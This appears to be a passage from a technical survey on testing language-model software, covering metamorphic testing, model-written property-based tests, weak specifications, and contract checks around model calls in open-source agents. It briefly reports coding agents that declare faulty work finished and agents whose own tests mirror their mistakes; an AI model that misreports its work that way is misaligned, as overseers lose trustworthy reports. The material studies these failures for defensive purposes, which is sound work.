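Each step can also produce a false alarm. The relation may not suit the source input. Replacing "tallest" with "highest" in a question about buildings does not change the answer, but replacing "great" with "superb" in a film review may rightly raise the review's sentiment score, and LLMorph allows scores to differ by only 0.1. Zheng and colleagues illustrate metamorphic testing by changing "good" to "excellent", which is safe only if the system sorts reviews into broad classes such as positive and negative.

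The transformation may change the input too much or too little. In one test, a relation that introduces misspellings turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about Chile. A model that can't answer the new question hasn't necessarily made a mistake. LLMorph uses ordinary code for simple changes and a language model for harder ones, such as paraphrases.

At the third step, two calls can give different answers by chance. Zheng and colleagues note that differences in hardware and software can cause this even when the model always picks its most likely next word.

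The comparison may also fail to recognise that two answers, such as "unknown" and "the passage doesn't say", mean the same thing. A looser threshold would cause fewer of these false alarms but miss more real faults. The developers chose thresholds that kept 75% of the real faults in a preliminary sample.

### Half a million tests

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) ran the main study with this tool, *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*. They searched 1,024 papers and found 44 that defined metamorphic relations for language software. They drew 191 distinct relations from these papers and implemented 36. They tested GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2 on four tasks: answering questions about a passage, judging whether one sentence follows from another, scoring sentiment, and naming the relation between two people or things in a text. They sampled 1,000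 texts for each task and ran 561,267 tests in total.

The models violated the relations in 18% of tests on average. The rate was 14% for GPT-4, 18% for Llama and 21% for Hermes 2. It was lowest for answering questions about a passage, at 12%, and highest for naming relations, at 32%. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures don't estimate the rates for current models. They also don't predict how often the same models would fail in use, because the average includes changes that few users would make, such as replacing letters with similar-looking digits.

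Failure rates for single relations ranged from 0% to 80%. The highest came from swapping two names in a relationship that has a direction. If the model first says that Charles I was the father of Charles II, it should say "son" when the names are swapped. "Successor" would also be true, but the tool might count it as a failure because it isn't the opposite of "father". Cho and colleagues warn that this task allows several right answers, yet they also list the relation among those with many failures and few false alarms, so the 80% is hard to interpret.

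A low failure rate may mean only that a relation rules out few answers. Two of the relations with almost no violations concern sentences that follow from one another. If sentence A implies B, and B implies C, the model must not answer that A contradicts C. It may answer that C follows from A or that the two are unrelated, so the relation rules out only one of three possible answers. Similarly, the proved property of ACAS Xu excluded only one piece of advice.

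The datasets came with correct answers, which metamorphic testing doesn't need but which let Cho and colleagues compare it with ordinary testing.

| | Answer to source input is right | Answer to source input is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation holds | 53% | 27% |
| Relation violated | 11% | 10% |

The source answer was wrong in about 37% of tests, and in nearly three-quarters of those the relation still held, usually because the model gave a similar wrong answer to the follow-up. In another 11% of tests, the relation failed although the source answer was right. Cho and colleagues count these as faults that ordinary testing would miss, since the follow-up answer is probably wrong, but some must be false alarms. A metamorphic oracle is therefore neither sound nor complete, in Barr and colleagues' terms, because it accepts consistent mistakes and rejects some correct answers.

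### How many violations were real

The three researchers examined more than 900 of the violations by hand and judged 62% to be real faults. They had drawn three violations from each combination of model, task and relation, so a relation that rarely failed counted as much as one that failed constantly. The share of real faults among all violations could therefore be quite different from 62%.

The false-positive rate varied from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation tested and the task. Answering questions about a passage and naming relations were the most error-prone tasks, because the model answers in its own words and the tool has to compare meanings. In the question task, 31% of false positives occurred because the tool failed to match "unknown" with a similar reply. In naming relations, 24% came from answers that differed but were both right. Scoring sentiment caused few comparison errors,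 and judging whether one sentence follows from another caused none, because there the model must choose one of three fixed labels.

Across all tasks, faulty transformations were the most common cause of false alarms. For the support agent, a relation based on the refund amount would avoid comparison errors because code can compare amounts exactly. But a paraphrase that changed "I want a refund" to "I want a replacement" would still cause a false alarm.

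### Why repeating a test doesn't settle the matter

Programmers call a test flaky if its result changes from run to run when nothing else has changed. To measure flakiness, Cho and colleagues reran all 99,099 failing tests nine times with the same pairs of inputs. 28% failed in all ten runs, 62% failed in at least six, and 8% never failed again.

One might expect real faults to recur and false alarms to disappear. The tests that the researchers had judged by hand show otherwise.

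| Kind of violation | Failed in at least six of ten runs | Failed in all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Real fault | 54% | 21% |
| False alarm, all causes | 51% | 23% |
| False alarm from a faulty transformation | 81% | 46% |
| False alarm from failing to match "unknown" with a similar reply | 13% | 0% |

If a transformation changes the meaning of a question, a good model will keep giving two different answers, because every rerun uses the same mismatched pair of questions. Errors in comparing the answers come and go, because they depend on how the model phrases its reply. Together, these two kinds of false alarm repeated about as often as the real faults did, which Cho and colleagues think is probably a coincidence.

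If 100 violations include 62 real faults and 38 false alarms, about 13 of the faults and 9 of the false alarms would fail all ten runs. About 60% of the violations that fail every run would therefore be real faults, which is no better than the original 62%. Repetition shows how reliably a model treats two inputs differently, but someone still has to decide whether the model should treat them differently.

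Cho and colleagues conclude that flakiness is not a major concern. That is reasonable if the aim is to find faults, since most failures recur. Flakiness matters more to a developer who runs each test once before and once after an update. Almost two-fifths of the failing tests failed in five runs or fewer, and many of these would switch between pass and fail even if the update had changed nothing. A later section covers the statistics of how many reruns justify a verdict.

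### Removing bad pairs before they reach the model

Since reruns can't identify bad pairs, testers have tried to remove them in advance. Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, did this for four small models trained to sort film reviews, news stories and software bug reports. They first looked for the word that mattered most to a prediction by hiding each word in turn and measuring how much the model's output changed. They then had a larger language model soften or remove that word, or insert a distracting one, with the aim of preserving the meaning.

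Each changed text must pass two automatic checks. In the first, a separate model estimates the probability that the original implies the new text and the probability that the new text implies the original, and both must exceed 0.08. The second rejects a text if the change makes it much less predictable to a language model, which usually means it reads unnaturally.

The checks reduced the apparent number of failures. When the testers deleted the most important word from film reviews, one model changed its answer 17.57% of the time. The figure fell to 1.71% when they counted only changes that passed both checks. The drop is unsurprising because a review that loses the word "superb" may no longer be positive.

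The lower figure isn't the true failure rate either. Chen and Besenk asked people to judge a sample of the changed texts. The judges agreed that 179 of the 189 texts that had passed the check on meaning (94.7%) kept their label. But they also agreed that 66 of the 108 texts the check had rejected kept theirs, so filtering removes valid tests too.

The limit of 0.08 is also very low. One of the paper's examples inserts "albeit terrible" after "fresh" in "It provides a fresh perspective". The new text scores 0.65 for meaning and passes both checks, although a model that stopped calling it positive would arguably be right.

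The method of changing the input affected the failure rate more than the choice of which word to target. Rewriting with a language model produced verified failures in 4.27% of tests on average, compared with 1.48% for plain deletion. Targeting the most important word instead of a random one raised the rate for rewriting only from 3.91% to 4.63%.

### Relations from logic, and newer models

Some relations preserve meaning by construction. *LGMT* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts with puzzles that ask whether a conclusion follows from some premises, each written in both English and formal logic. A rule changes the logical formula into an equivalent one, and a language model translates the result into English. For example, "all birds can fly" becomes "anything that cannot fly is not a bird". The answer must stay the same. By contrast, replacing "car" with the broader word "vehicle" in a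 premise can make a valid conclusion invalid.

Zhou and colleagues defined 20 such relations and ran 3,091 pairs on six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All six models gave inconsistent answers to some equivalent puzzles. They were especially sensitive to new names for a puzzle's things and properties and to changes in its conclusion. Worked examples with step-by-step reasoning reduced the inconsistency but did not eliminate it. An audit of sampled violations suggested that few were false alarms.

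This is better evidence about recent models than the LLMorph figures, although even GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 date from late 2025, and newer models may do better. It also covers a narrower ability. The formulas are guaranteed to be equivalent, but their translation into English can be wrong, and some of the resulting sentences are ones hardly anyone would write. One relation adds a false alternative to the conclusion, as in "TikTok has chat features or video features, or five times five equals one". A model that gets this wrong has made a logical error, but it might never make that error with a customer.

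If better models have fewer real faults and the transformations stay the same, false alarms will make up a growing share of the violations a tester has to read, because a bad pair produces a violation however good the model is.

### Choosing which relations to run

A tester can't run every combination of the 191 relations. *Search-based Selection of Metamorphic Relations for Optimized Robustness Testing* (Hyun, Ali and Babar, 2025) automates the choice with genetic algorithms. Each algorithm keeps a population of 100 candidate test suites, with 3 to 30 relations in each. It scores the suites, combines and randomly alters the best ones to produce the next generation, and repeats. Suites score higher if they cause more failures and lower if they make the model read and write more text, because providers charge for it.

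Hyun and colleagues score each change by multiplying its failure rate by the similarity between the original and changed texts, because counting failures alone would favour changes that turn the text into nonsense. A change with a 33% failure rate and a similarity of 0.87 scores 0.29, while one with a 68% failure rate and a similarity of 0.11 scores 0.07.

All four algorithms tested beat random search on Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, for both sentiment analysis and summarising. The one that found the best suites took 12 to 18 hours per search on sentiment analysis, about three times as long as the others. The searches repeatedly produced the same few changes: writing "meet" as "m33t", adding random words, and replacing words with synonyms.

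These are sensible relations to try first, but the search looks for violations without separating real faults from false alarms. Two similar texts can have different right answers, and replacing words with synonyms can legitimately change a sentiment score. A search that rewards violations may therefore favour relations that often raise false alarms. A tester could reduce this risk by checking a sample from each relation by hand and rewarding only the estimated number of real faults.

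### Generating tests is easy, shrinking them is not

Property-based testing's approach to generating inputs also works well for language models. The metamorphic relation is the property, and the generator is any collection of suitable text together with the transformation. Like QuickCheck, LLMorph discards inputs that don't meet a relation's conditions. Claessen and Hughes's warning about conditions applies here too, since a relation about comparisons, for example, will use only texts that contain a comparison.

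Shrinking is harder, because a shortened text may be a different question or no question at all. When QuickCheck shortens a failing list, the property still has a definite meaning for the shorter list. If a test has a known answer, deleting one "not" can make that answer wrong. Shrinking works better with a metamorphic test, because the two inputs only have to match each other, so the tool can shorten the source and apply the transformation again. But if the tool shortened the glacier question to "What features?", there would be no right answer, and two different replies would no longer reveal a fault.

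Flakiness also makes failing tests harder to shorten. Suppose a pair of inputs fails half the time, and a cut leaves the fault intact. If the tool reruns the shorter pair once, there is a 50% chance that the pair will pass and the tool will wrongly undo the cut. With five reruns, the chance of no failure falls to about 3%, but each attempted cut then takes ten calls to the model. A tool that accepts a cut after any failure may also produce a shorter test that fails much less often than the original.

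For some relations, a tester can shrink the change instead of the text. If a follow-up with eight added spaces causes a failure, the tool can remove the spaces one at a time, keeping each removal if the test still fails. The source doesn't change and the follow-up becomes more like it, so the meaning is unlikely to drift. This works for typing errors and extra spaces, but a paraphrase is harder to undo in parts, because half of the old sentence joined to half of the new one may not make sense.

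### What a developer can conclude and repair

A violation of an invariance relation proves that at least one of the two answers is wrong, provided the transformation preserved what it should and the comparison was right. It doesn't show which answer is wrong or why. In conventional software, as Terragni points out, a failing test leads to a place in the code, whereas the cause of a model's mistake may lie in its training.

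Developers can fix some faults without changing the model. In the glacier example, a program that strips extra spaces before each call would prevent the failure. No such clean-up exists for paraphrases, so a developer might reword the instructions, restrict the permitted answers, or train the model further. Any of these can change the model's behaviour on other inputs, which is a reason to retest all the relations after a repair. For refunds, a monitor that blocks excessive payments would be safer.

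Terragni recommends that teams start with five to ten relations specific to their system, run them whenever the model or its instructions change, and watch the failure rate. False alarms do less harm here than when looking for individual faults. If the team reuses the same pairs, the bad ones will add a similar number of violations before and after the change, so a clear rise in the rate probably means something got worse. However, the rate would fall if the model became more consistently wrong, so the team also needs some tests with known answers.

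Further training also requires known answers, because a violation shows only that two answers conflict. Cho and colleagues suggest using violations to decide which inputs people should label. People would then label inputs that produced conflicting answers, but they would miss the 27% of tests in which the model was wrong and the relation still held.

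## Letting language models write the properties

Cho and colleagues took their metamorphic relations from published papers. Language models can now propose properties from a program's documentation or code. Kiro, a commercial coding tool, translates specifications written in ordinary language into executable properties and generates test cases from them. This saves a lot of work, but a system can satisfy a bad contract and still misbehave, so someone has to check the contract too.

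### Unsound and weak specifications

Suppose the online shop uses a language model to summarise customer conversations for its staff, and a second model proposes a contract requiring the summary to be shorter than the conversation. A specification is weak if it allows wrong behaviour, and this one does. An empty summary satisfies it, and so does a short summary saying that the customer got a refund when the agent refused one.

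The same contract also rejects some good summaries. If the whole conversation is "Refund?", then "The customer wants a refund" is a correct summary but longer than its source. A specification that rejects correct behaviour is unsound. (For oracles, Barr and colleagues use the word the other way round: an unsound oracle accepts wrong behaviour.)

A precondition that limits the contract to conversations of at least 100 words would fix the second problem but not the first. The developer could strengthen the contract by requiring every sum of money in the summary to appear in the conversation. That would catch an invented refund of €400, but it would also reject a correct summary that reports refunds of €30 and €10 as a total of €40.

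Unsound properties are easier to notice than weak ones because they raise false alarms, while tests of a weak property simply pass. False alarms are a nuisance in testing and can do more harm in operation. *LLM-based Property-based Test Generation for Guardrailing Cyber-Physical Systems* (Etemadi, Sirjani and colleagues, 2025) proposes using model-written properties to monitor machinery as it runs, where a false alarm might stop a machine that is working normally.

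### Measuring weakness with mutants

Mutation testing measures how weak a set of tests is by introducing faults on purpose and counting how many the tests catch. Each faulty version is a mutant. A test kills a mutant by failing on it, and a mutant that passes every test survives. To make mutants for the summariser, a tester can take a good summary of a long conversation about a €40 refund and damage it in several ways.

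| Mutant | Contract on length only | Contract on length and sums of money |
|---|---|---|
| Return the whole conversation | Killed | Killed |
| Return nothing | Survives | Survives |
| Change €40 to €400 | Survives | Killed |
| Say that the agent refused the refund | Survives | Survives |

The second contract kills two of the four mutants, and the two that survive show which checks it still lacks. A mutation score is meaningful only if the contract also accepts correct outputs, because a contract that rejected every summary would kill every mutant.

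In *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?* (2023), Vikram, Sunshine and colleagues used mutants to evaluate model-written tests of 40 functions from Python libraries. Their method, Proptest-AI, gives a model the documentation of one function, asks for up to five properties, and then asks for a test of each. They ran every test 1,000 times and called a test valid if it caused no run-time errors and sound if none of its checks failed. With GPT-4, the best of three models, 42% of the tests were both valid and sound.

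One unsound test required numpy.cumsum, which computes running totals, to return an array of the same shape as its input, but the documentation guarantees this only in some cases. The definition of soundness assumes that the library is correct, so a test that found a real bug would count as unsound. Classifications based on this definition agreed closely with human judgements of a sample. The assumption is reasonable for mature libraries, but it would make no sense for code that a model had just written.

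To measure how weak the tests were, Vikram and colleagues had GPT-4 list five properties for each function and write mutants that broke them. In five attempts, the best method produced a valid and sound test that killed at least one mutant for only 41 of the 200 properties. But some of the properties were doubtful. One was that running totals never decrease, and GPT-4 broke it with a mutant that returned the totals in reverse order. Running totals do decrease whenever a number after the first is negative, so a good test should not check this property.

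### From Python functions to compilers and databases

Since then, agents have begun to run the tests they write and to revise those that raise false alarms. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compares Proptest-AI with one such system, Agentic-PBT, which directs a coding agent to read a program's code and documentation, propose properties that the program is meant to have, and test them. When a test fails, the agent decides whether the failure is a bug or a false alarm. It then reports the bug or revises the test.

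Earlier evaluations of both systems had covered only Python libraries. Naziri and colleagues chose ten programs in five areas:

- deep learning libraries: JAX and PyTorch
- databases: PostgreSQL and ArangoDB
- system software: OpenSSH, for remote login, and cronie, which runs scheduled jobs
- compilers: GCC and Clang
- engines that serve language models: vLLM and SGLang

Most of these programs take text in their own language, such as database queries or C programs, so a test has to generate text that the program accepts and work out what the program should do with it. For cronie, the agent wrote a 92-line Python model of the behavior described in the manual page and compared the model's predictions with the times cronie listed. For a job due every second day of the week from Sunday, cronie also listed midnight on Monday, when the job was not due.

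Naziri and colleagues ran both systems with two models, Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3-Flash, on 30 features of each program. With Opus 5, Agentic-PBT wrote 2,352 valid tests for about $670, and Proptest-AI wrote 6,853 for about the same price. A test counted as valid as long as the standard Python test runner could run it, so these counts aren't comparable with the 42% from the earlier study.

To judge soundness, two of the researchers examined 30 distinct failures from each system. They counted a failure as real if, for example, the program had violated its documentation. Nine of Agentic-PBT's failures were real, compared with four of Proptest-AI's, but the samples are too small to confirm a difference. If these rates are right, a developer would read about three Agentic-PBT failures to find a real one, or seven or eight from Proptest-AI. Most of the sampled Agentic-PBT failures were false alarms,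 even though the agent had already tried to remove false alarms. The sample contained only failures, so this doesn't mean that most of the system's tests were unsound.

A larger search with Agentic-PBT covered 742 features and led to 180 bug reports. The programs' developers confirmed 109, rejected 3 and had not yet decided on 68. Other people had already reported 44 of the confirmed bugs, but only after the training cutoff of the model that found them, so it couldn't have learned of them in training. The other 65 were new, and developers had fixed 23. Only 24 of the 180 reports concerned crashes, uncaught exceptions or hangs. The rest concerned wrong results, which a tool that looks only for crashes would miss.

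The rejection rate was low in large part because of filtering. An agent discarded the failures it classified as false alarms, and the researchers reproduced every remaining candidate before reporting it. They did not review the discarded failures, which may have included some real bugs.

The study provides less evidence about weakness, because it measured how much of each program's code the tests reached and which bugs they found, but not how many mutants they killed. Some of the weakness was deliberate. Agentic-PBT is instructed to prefer missing some valid inputs to generating invalid ones, and its test of one PostgreSQL function skips any query that the server rejects, so it can't detect when the server rejects a valid one. Revision can also weaken a test. The agent found and reported a failure in a PyTorch function, but its final test no longer generated the inputs that had caused the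 failure. Naziri and colleagues recommend recording the inputs that a test-writing system excludes.

### Where the properties came from

A property taken from a manual can expose code that disagrees with the manual, whereas one taken from the code is more likely to repeat the code's mistakes. Naziri and colleagues therefore sampled 500 of Agentic-PBT's tests, 50 for each program, and looked for the source of each property. Claude Opus 5.5 labelled the tests and named the passage that stated each property. Gemini 3.1 Pro independently relabelled 100 of them, and one of the researchers settled disagreements.

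After weighting the sample to represent all the tests, they found that 78% of the tests checked a property stated in documentation and 14% checked one stated in code. For 5%, the labels named no source. Most of the remaining properties came from the programs' existing tests or from other artefacts such as standards. For the engines that serve language models, only 56% of the properties were stated in documentation, and 38% were stated in code. Some of the tests for these engines compare two runs, as metamorphic tests do. For example, one checks that a response stays the same whatever other requests the engine is handling.

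The percentages make the labels look more certain than they are. The two models agreed on the type of source for 75 of the 100 tests. In 15 of the 25 disagreements, Gemini found no source where Claude had named one. The researcher agreed with Claude in 21 of the 25, but the 5% depends on how closely a passage must match a property to count as stating it. A documented property can also be unsound if the manual is out of date or the model misread it.

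### Testing the specification itself

The same problem affects proofs. In Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, a program can come with a proof that it meets its specification. If the specification is weak, the proof may be valid and the program still wrong. Sergey (2026), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications*, a blog post with Yueyang Feng, explains how to find such specifications without proving anything. The method starts with test cases, each an input and its intended output, and makes three checks:

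1. The input satisfies the precondition. Otherwise the specification doesn't cover the test case.
2. The postcondition accepts the intended output. If it doesn't, the specification is unsound, or the test case is wrong.
3. The postcondition rejects every other output. If it accepts one, the specification is weak.

The third check can't cover every possible output, and random outputs rarely reveal a fault. The tool therefore also makes small changes to the intended output, such as adding 1 to a number or inserting an element into a list. This resembles mutation testing but doesn't require a faulty program.

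A specification for sorting might require the result to be in ascending order and to contain every element of the input. It would then accept [0] as the result of sorting an empty list, because it doesn't forbid extra elements. A published Lean specification had a subtler fault. The task was to write a number in binary between two copies of "db", so that 0 becomes "db0db", but the specification also accepted "db/db" for 0. It converted characters to digits by subtracting the character code of "0". The code of "/" is one lower, and Lean replaces negative results with zero when it subtracts natural numbers, so the specification read "/" as the digit 0.

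The tool flagged 13 of the 188 specifications it tested in VERINA and 18 of 104 in CLEVER, two benchmarks for verified programming. That is about 10% of specifications that people had written and published as reference answers. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, Kurin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 18 problems in CLEVER were 16 weak specifications, one specification that may have been incorrect, and one bug in a reference program. An AI prover helped raise the VERINA total to 16, but checking with it took about eight hours, while testing found its 13 in nine minutes.

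Microsoft Research's *Spotting Specification Gaps with Small Proof-Oriented Tests* (2026) describes a proof-based alternative. For example, a verifier must prove from the specification alone that sorting [3, 1, 2] gives [1, 2, 3]. The proof fails if the specification allows any other result. Sergey reports that this works well in languages whose verifiers automate most proofs, but was too slow and costly in Lean.

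The third check assumes that each input has only one correct output, which is false for a summariser. For each conversation, a tester could instead collect several good summaries and several damaged ones, and check that the contract accepts the good ones and rejects the damaged ones.

Feng and colleagues also had a model write its own specifications for the 188 VERINA tasks. They judged 183 correct or defensible. A language model's review had missed seven faulty specifications, and testing caught two of them. Three of the remaining five wrongly restricted inputs or outputs in unusual cases. The same model had written the test cases, and none happened to break those restrictions.

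### When one model writes both the code and the tests

If a model takes "refund the approved amount" to mean the approved amount plus €5 postage, its code will refund €45 when €40 was approved, and its property may require €45 too. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) calls this a common-mode failure, in which the code and the tests agree because they share one misreading. *TDD-Agent* (2026) describes an agent that writes tests and revises its code against them. In most of the agent's failures, its code passed the tests it had written but failed hidden ones.

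Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured part of the loss. They collected faulty solutions that five models had written for programming exercises, leaving out faults that were easy to expose, and asked each model to write tests. A fault counted as detected only if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one. Models detected about 14% of faults when they wrote the tests in the same conversation as the faulty code, and 25% when they started a new conversation with only the task description.

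Asking a model to reason step by step or to check its own tests did not close the gap. Line coverage, the share of code lines that the tests ran, did not explain it either. Coverage was above 95% for most models whether or not they saw the code, so a developer who looked only at coverage would not notice the difference.

The experiment shows how much worse a model's tests get when it sees its faulty code, but not the full effect of using one model to write both the code and the tests, because even the better tests came from the model that had made the mistake. It also used smaller models, such as GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and ordinary unit tests. The effect on properties could be smaller, since a model can often state a property without working out the exact answer.

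More capable models still have trouble judging code. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave sequences of 20 programming requests to ten coding agents running models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The agents' own tests barely made them less likely to report faulty work as finished. When the ten models reviewed finished code, seven were weak oracles that accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations, and the other three were unsound oracles that rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones.

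An independent check helped even when it gave little detail. In one experiment, hidden tests based on the original developers' tests checked the agents' work on each request. When the work failed, the agents were told only that verification had failed. With one chance to repair each failure, they completed 59% of the sequences on average, up from 51%. For its support agent, the shop could have a person write the property for the refund limit. It could then give a fresh session the refund policy, but not the code, and ask it to propose further properties. Using a different model for that session might remove more of the shared mistakes.

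## Checks around 496 model calls in 40 open-source agents

A well-written property for the refund limit protects the shop only if code enforces it when the support agent tries to pay a refund. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how well real agents enforce such rules. It covers 40 popular open-source systems, including the coding agents Codex and Gemini CLI and the financial agent TradingAgents. Together the systems have 13.4 million lines of code and 496 call sites, places where the program sends a request to a language model and acts on the reply.

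One model reply can contain several outputs, such as a tool to call and a message to display. The researchers found 917 outputs and traced each one to the code that uses it. Of these, 48% can determine which operations run next or can themselves run as code. Nearly three-quarters of that 48% go only to the program or to other models, so no person reads them. Of them, 40% are free text, which is harder to check than, say, a choice from a fixed list.

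### Three phases and three levels of assurance

Weng and colleagues treat each model call as the program in a Hoare triple. Because the reply can vary, the postcondition is certain to hold only where the surrounding program checks it. The contract for a call has three phases:

- A precondition restricts when the program makes the call and with which inputs. The shop's program might wait until the policy service has returned an approved amount.
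- A prompt constraint shapes the request. The program might tell the model to propose no more than the approved amount.
- A postcondition restricts which replies the program accepts. The program might reject any proposal above the approved amount.

Each constraint also has one of three assurance levels. A prompt-only constraint appears in the prompt, but the program never checks it. For example, TradingAgents prompts a model to pick at most eight market indicators by their exact names, but its code checks only that the reply contains a tool call. A code-checked constraint is tested by the program. UFO, an agent that operates a computer, compares each reply with a declared data type. A capability-bound constraint holds because the model cannot break it. For instance, one analyst in TradingAgents can call only four tools.

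The shop could make its refund limit capability-bound by building a payment tool that takes only an order number and looks up the approved amount itself. Weng and colleagues write that a capability-bound constraint "does not fail at all", which is slightly too strong, because the tool could have a bug. But the model couldn't enter an amount, even if a customer persuaded it to try.

### Who decides what a call should check

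A missing check leaves no trace in the code, so the researchers needed a second contract to compare with the one the code implements. They used four agents, all running GPT-5.6 Sol, and limited what each could see:

1. The first agent reads the code and describes what the call is for, how the program uses the outputs, and how they may legitimately vary. The description must remain true if developers replace the current prompt, parser and checks.
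2. The second sees only this description. It lists ways the call could fail and proposes constraints to prevent them. It keeps a constraint only if some failure could happen without it, if it rejects no legitimate output, and if the other constraints don't already imply it. The result is the expected contract.
3. The third sees only the code and lists the constraints that the program contains. This is the implemented contract.
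4. The fourth compares the two. It marks each expected constraint as satisfied, partial, misplaced (in a later phase or at a weaker assurance level), missing, or conflicting, which means that the program allows what the constraint forbids.

The separation is a safeguard because Konstantinou and colleagues found that models wrote worse tests after seeing faulty code. An agent that knew only that the call proposes refunds for approved claims would probably expect a refund limit, while one that had read the shop's code might not notice that the limit was missing. Still, the description comes from an agent that has read the code, and all four agents may share one model's blind spots.

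Three of the researchers reviewed the results and made 17,428 judgments. Two worked independently, and the third settled their 604 disagreements. They couldn't see the code when they judged the expected contracts. Their agreement looks excellent by Gwet's AC1, which ranged from 0.91 to 0.99, but much weaker by Cohen's kappa, which was 0.60 for the expected contracts and 0.33 for whether the descriptions were free of implementation details.

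Kappa and AC1 both correct for chance agreement, but they give different values when nearly all the labels are the same. Suppose two reviewers judge 100 descriptions. Both accept 92, both reject 2, and each rejects 3 that the other accepts. They agree on 94%, and AC1 is 0.93, but kappa is only 0.37. Both rejected only 2 of the 8 descriptions that at least one of them rejected. High agreement of this kind shows that the reviewers rarely objected, but not that they would have written the same contract.

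A language model proposed what each call should check, and three researchers approved or corrected its proposals without input from the systems' developers. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts might choose slightly different constraints. They also point out that 15% of the expected constraints had no counterpart in the code, which shows that the expected contracts weren't simply copied from the implemented ones. However, overly strict contracts would also include constraints missing from the code.

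### Many checks, few complete contracts

The programs contained 5,017 constraints and enforced 78% of them through code or limited capabilities. In the prompt phase, however, 67% were only requests in the prompt, with nothing to enforce them. Some of these are unavoidable, since no code can verify that a model has reasoned carefully. But across all phases, 268 of the prompt-only constraints concerned form, such as the length of a list, which code can always check.

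After the call, code checked 97% of the constraints. Most of this code keeps the program running. The most common kinds extract the usable part of a reply (557 constraints) or handle errors and retry (479). Only 114 constraints test whether a value is in a permitted set or range.

Of the 2,699 constraints in the expected contracts, 63% were unmet. The largest group, 39% of all constraints, was partially met, usually because the program checked the right property but only for some values or on some code paths. Another 15% were missing, 5% conflicting and 4% misplaced. Postconditions had the highest unmet rate, 72%, despite all the code that handles replies. The rate was only slightly lower at call sites whose outputs can steer the program (61%) than at the rest (66%).

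Of the call sites, 82% had code checks both before and after the call, but only 26 of 492 (5.3%) satisfied their whole expected contract. That measure is strict, because a site fails if it misses one constraint. The average site had between five and six expected constraints, so if programs satisfied 90% of them, with the failures scattered at random, only a little over half of the sites would satisfy everything. The median site satisfied a third of its contract, which better shows how far the programs fell short.

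Ten recurring patterns account for 99% of the gaps. The six commonest are below, with invented examples for the support agent.

| Pattern | Gaps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked inputs | 330 | The program asks for a refund proposal before it has an approved amount |
| Unchecked content | 253 | It accepts a case summary without checking that it describes the right order |
| Partial format check | 249 | It checks that a proposal has an amount, but not that the amount is positive |
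| Underspecified prompt | 242 | The request doesn't mention that postage is non-refundable |
| Fail-open handling | 146 | An unreadable answer from a fraud check counts as approval |
| Unvalidated action | 138 | The program runs whichever tool the model names, even one it never offered |

Fail-open handling is less common than the first four patterns but accounts for 44% of the conflicting constraints. In one system, an optional policy check uses a model to decide whether to allow a tool call. If the reply is empty or unreadable, or the request fails, the program allows the call. Two later guards would block the call if the check reported an error, but the check reports an approval instead.

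A contract can prevent this by stating what should happen after each kind of violation. In *MLGuard*, Wong, Barnett and colleagues (2023) proposed a format for such contracts but had not yet tested it. In their example, a model detects epileptic seizures from brain recordings. A recording in the wrong format triggers an error, while one that looks unlike the training data triggers only a logged warning.

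### How many of the gaps mattered

The researchers then examined by hand what each of the 1,697 gaps could cause. In 290 cases (17%), a bad value could get through and cause a security problem. In 114 (7% of all gaps), enforcing the unmet constraint would remove or reduce the danger. Many of the other gaps could still cause a failed run or a poor answer, but the researchers didn't count those effects in this analysis.

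The 114 gaps came from 60 underlying faults, and 38 of those faults caused the predicted harm in tests. Most of the tests used a single model, deepseek-v4-flash, so they show that the harm is possible but not how often it would happen with each system's usual model. Of the 22 faults that never caused harm, 15 were harmless because the model or its provider's safety system declined to produce the bad value. A developer who switches models could lose that protection even if the rest of the system stays the same.

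Small patches that enforced the expected constraints stopped the original problem for all 38 faults and fully fixed 23 of them. Some of the rest needed a judgment about meaning that simple code can't make. The tests support the expected contracts for the 68 gaps involved in these faults, but they don't show how many of the other 1,629 constraints the systems' developers would have wanted.

### A contract layer around one call

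Developers don't have to write all these checks from scratch for every call. Leoveanu-Condrei (2025), in *A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design*, describes a reusable layer based on Meyer's design by contract. Suppose the shop uses it for a call that returns a refund proposal with an order number, an amount and a message to the customer:

1. The layer checks the types of the inputs, for example that the approved amount is a number.
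2. It checks the preconditions, such as whether the order belongs to this customer.
3. The model generates a proposal, guided by the instructions and the declared types.
4. The layer checks the types of the output. If the approved amount is €40 and the model proposes €400, the proposal passes, because 400 is a number.
5. It checks the meaning of the output. The proposal now fails because €400 is more than €40.
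6. The layer sends the model the error message, along with any from earlier attempts, and asks for a correction. If the model now proposes €40, the layer accepts it. Otherwise it tries again, up to a fixed limit.

Leoveanu-Condrei reports no experiments. Two features of the layer would be risky for refunds. First, it can use a model to repair inputs as well as outputs. If the approved amount were missing, a model might fill it in, when the program should get it from the policy service. Second, when the retries run out, the layer can return the model's unchecked output without raising an error, so that "contract failures never prevent system operation". This fail-open handling is reasonable for a summary that staff will read, but for a payment the shop should use the layer's other option, a safe default such as a refund of zero.

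Widely used tools make similar choices. BAML is a language in which developers declare model calls as functions with typed outputs. According to BAML's *Checks and Asserts*, a failed assertion normally raises an error, while a failed check is only recorded alongside the output. If an assertion fails on an item in a list, however, BAML removes that item instead of raising an error. A program could therefore receive two refund proposals when the model had made three, with no error to show that one was removed.

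The same documentation contains a check called "exact_citation_match" that tests only whether a quotation is non-empty. It demonstrates the syntax, but a developer who copied it would accept any invented quotation, even though the check's name suggests that quotations are verified.

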